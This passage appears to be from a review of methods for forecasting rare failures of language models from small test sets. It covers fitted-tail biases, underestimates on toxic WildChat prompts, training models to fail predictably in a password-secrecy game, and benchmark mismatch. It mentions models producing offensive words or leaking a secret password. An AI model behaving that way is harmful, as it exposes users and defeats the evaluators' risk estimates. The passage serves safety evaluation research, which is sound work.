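*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the straight-line forecast. The tail of the scores must stay nearly straight out to the rarest future prompt, and the test set must include the kinds of prompt that will have the highest scores. The forecast is too low if the tail bends towards higher scores, or if a dangerous kind of prompt is common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the test.

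They also found a bias in the other direction. Even if the tail is exactly straight, a line fitted to the top ten points in the usual way gives forecasts that are too high on average. This may partly explain why the method of Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than it underestimated, but evaluators can't rely on this bias as a safety margin.

On real conversations, the error went the other way. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of user chats, and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although they had split the prompts at random and the second set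 was only about eight times as large. They chose this example to show a large error, but eight of the 40 sets of prompts for that model had larger underestimates.

A random split makes the two sets alike on average, but the smaller set may still lack some kinds of prompt. In the earlier example, where one prompt in 1,000 failed 10% of the time, 100 test prompts would probably include only harmless ones. A line fitted to their highest scores would describe the tail of the harmless prompts. As with other failures that have a separate cause, fitting a better curve wouldn't reveal the missing kind.

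Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They train it so that a line through its scores on a small set of prompts predicts its highest scores on a larger set. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, the training reduced the forecast's squared error on new prompts by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. The approach is promising, but an evaluator would still have to show that the model is equally predictable on kinds of prompts that the training left out.

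In practice, the forecast would also have to extrapolate much further. Jones and colleagues went at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, while going from 1,000 test prompts to the 2.5 billion messages that ChatGPT received each day in mid-2025 would take more than six. Jones and colleagues expect their method to extend that far, but nobody can check the forecast directly without running billions of prompts.

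All these methods also depend on where the prompts come from. Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the future prompts from the same source, and left the problem of changes in users' prompts to later work. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user messages and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the messages. A failure rate measured on such a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use, though the mismatch isn't necessarily a fault if the benchmark is meant to imitate attackers.

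*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimated rates of rare behaviour depend on how the prompts are generated. The researchers draw random numbers from a normal distribution, turn them into strings of tokens by a fixed rule, and estimate how often a model's answer is extremely long or repetitive. The numbers are exactly normal and anyone can reproduce them, yet the estimated probabilities changed substantially when the researchers used a different rule to turn the numbers into text. They therefore present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.
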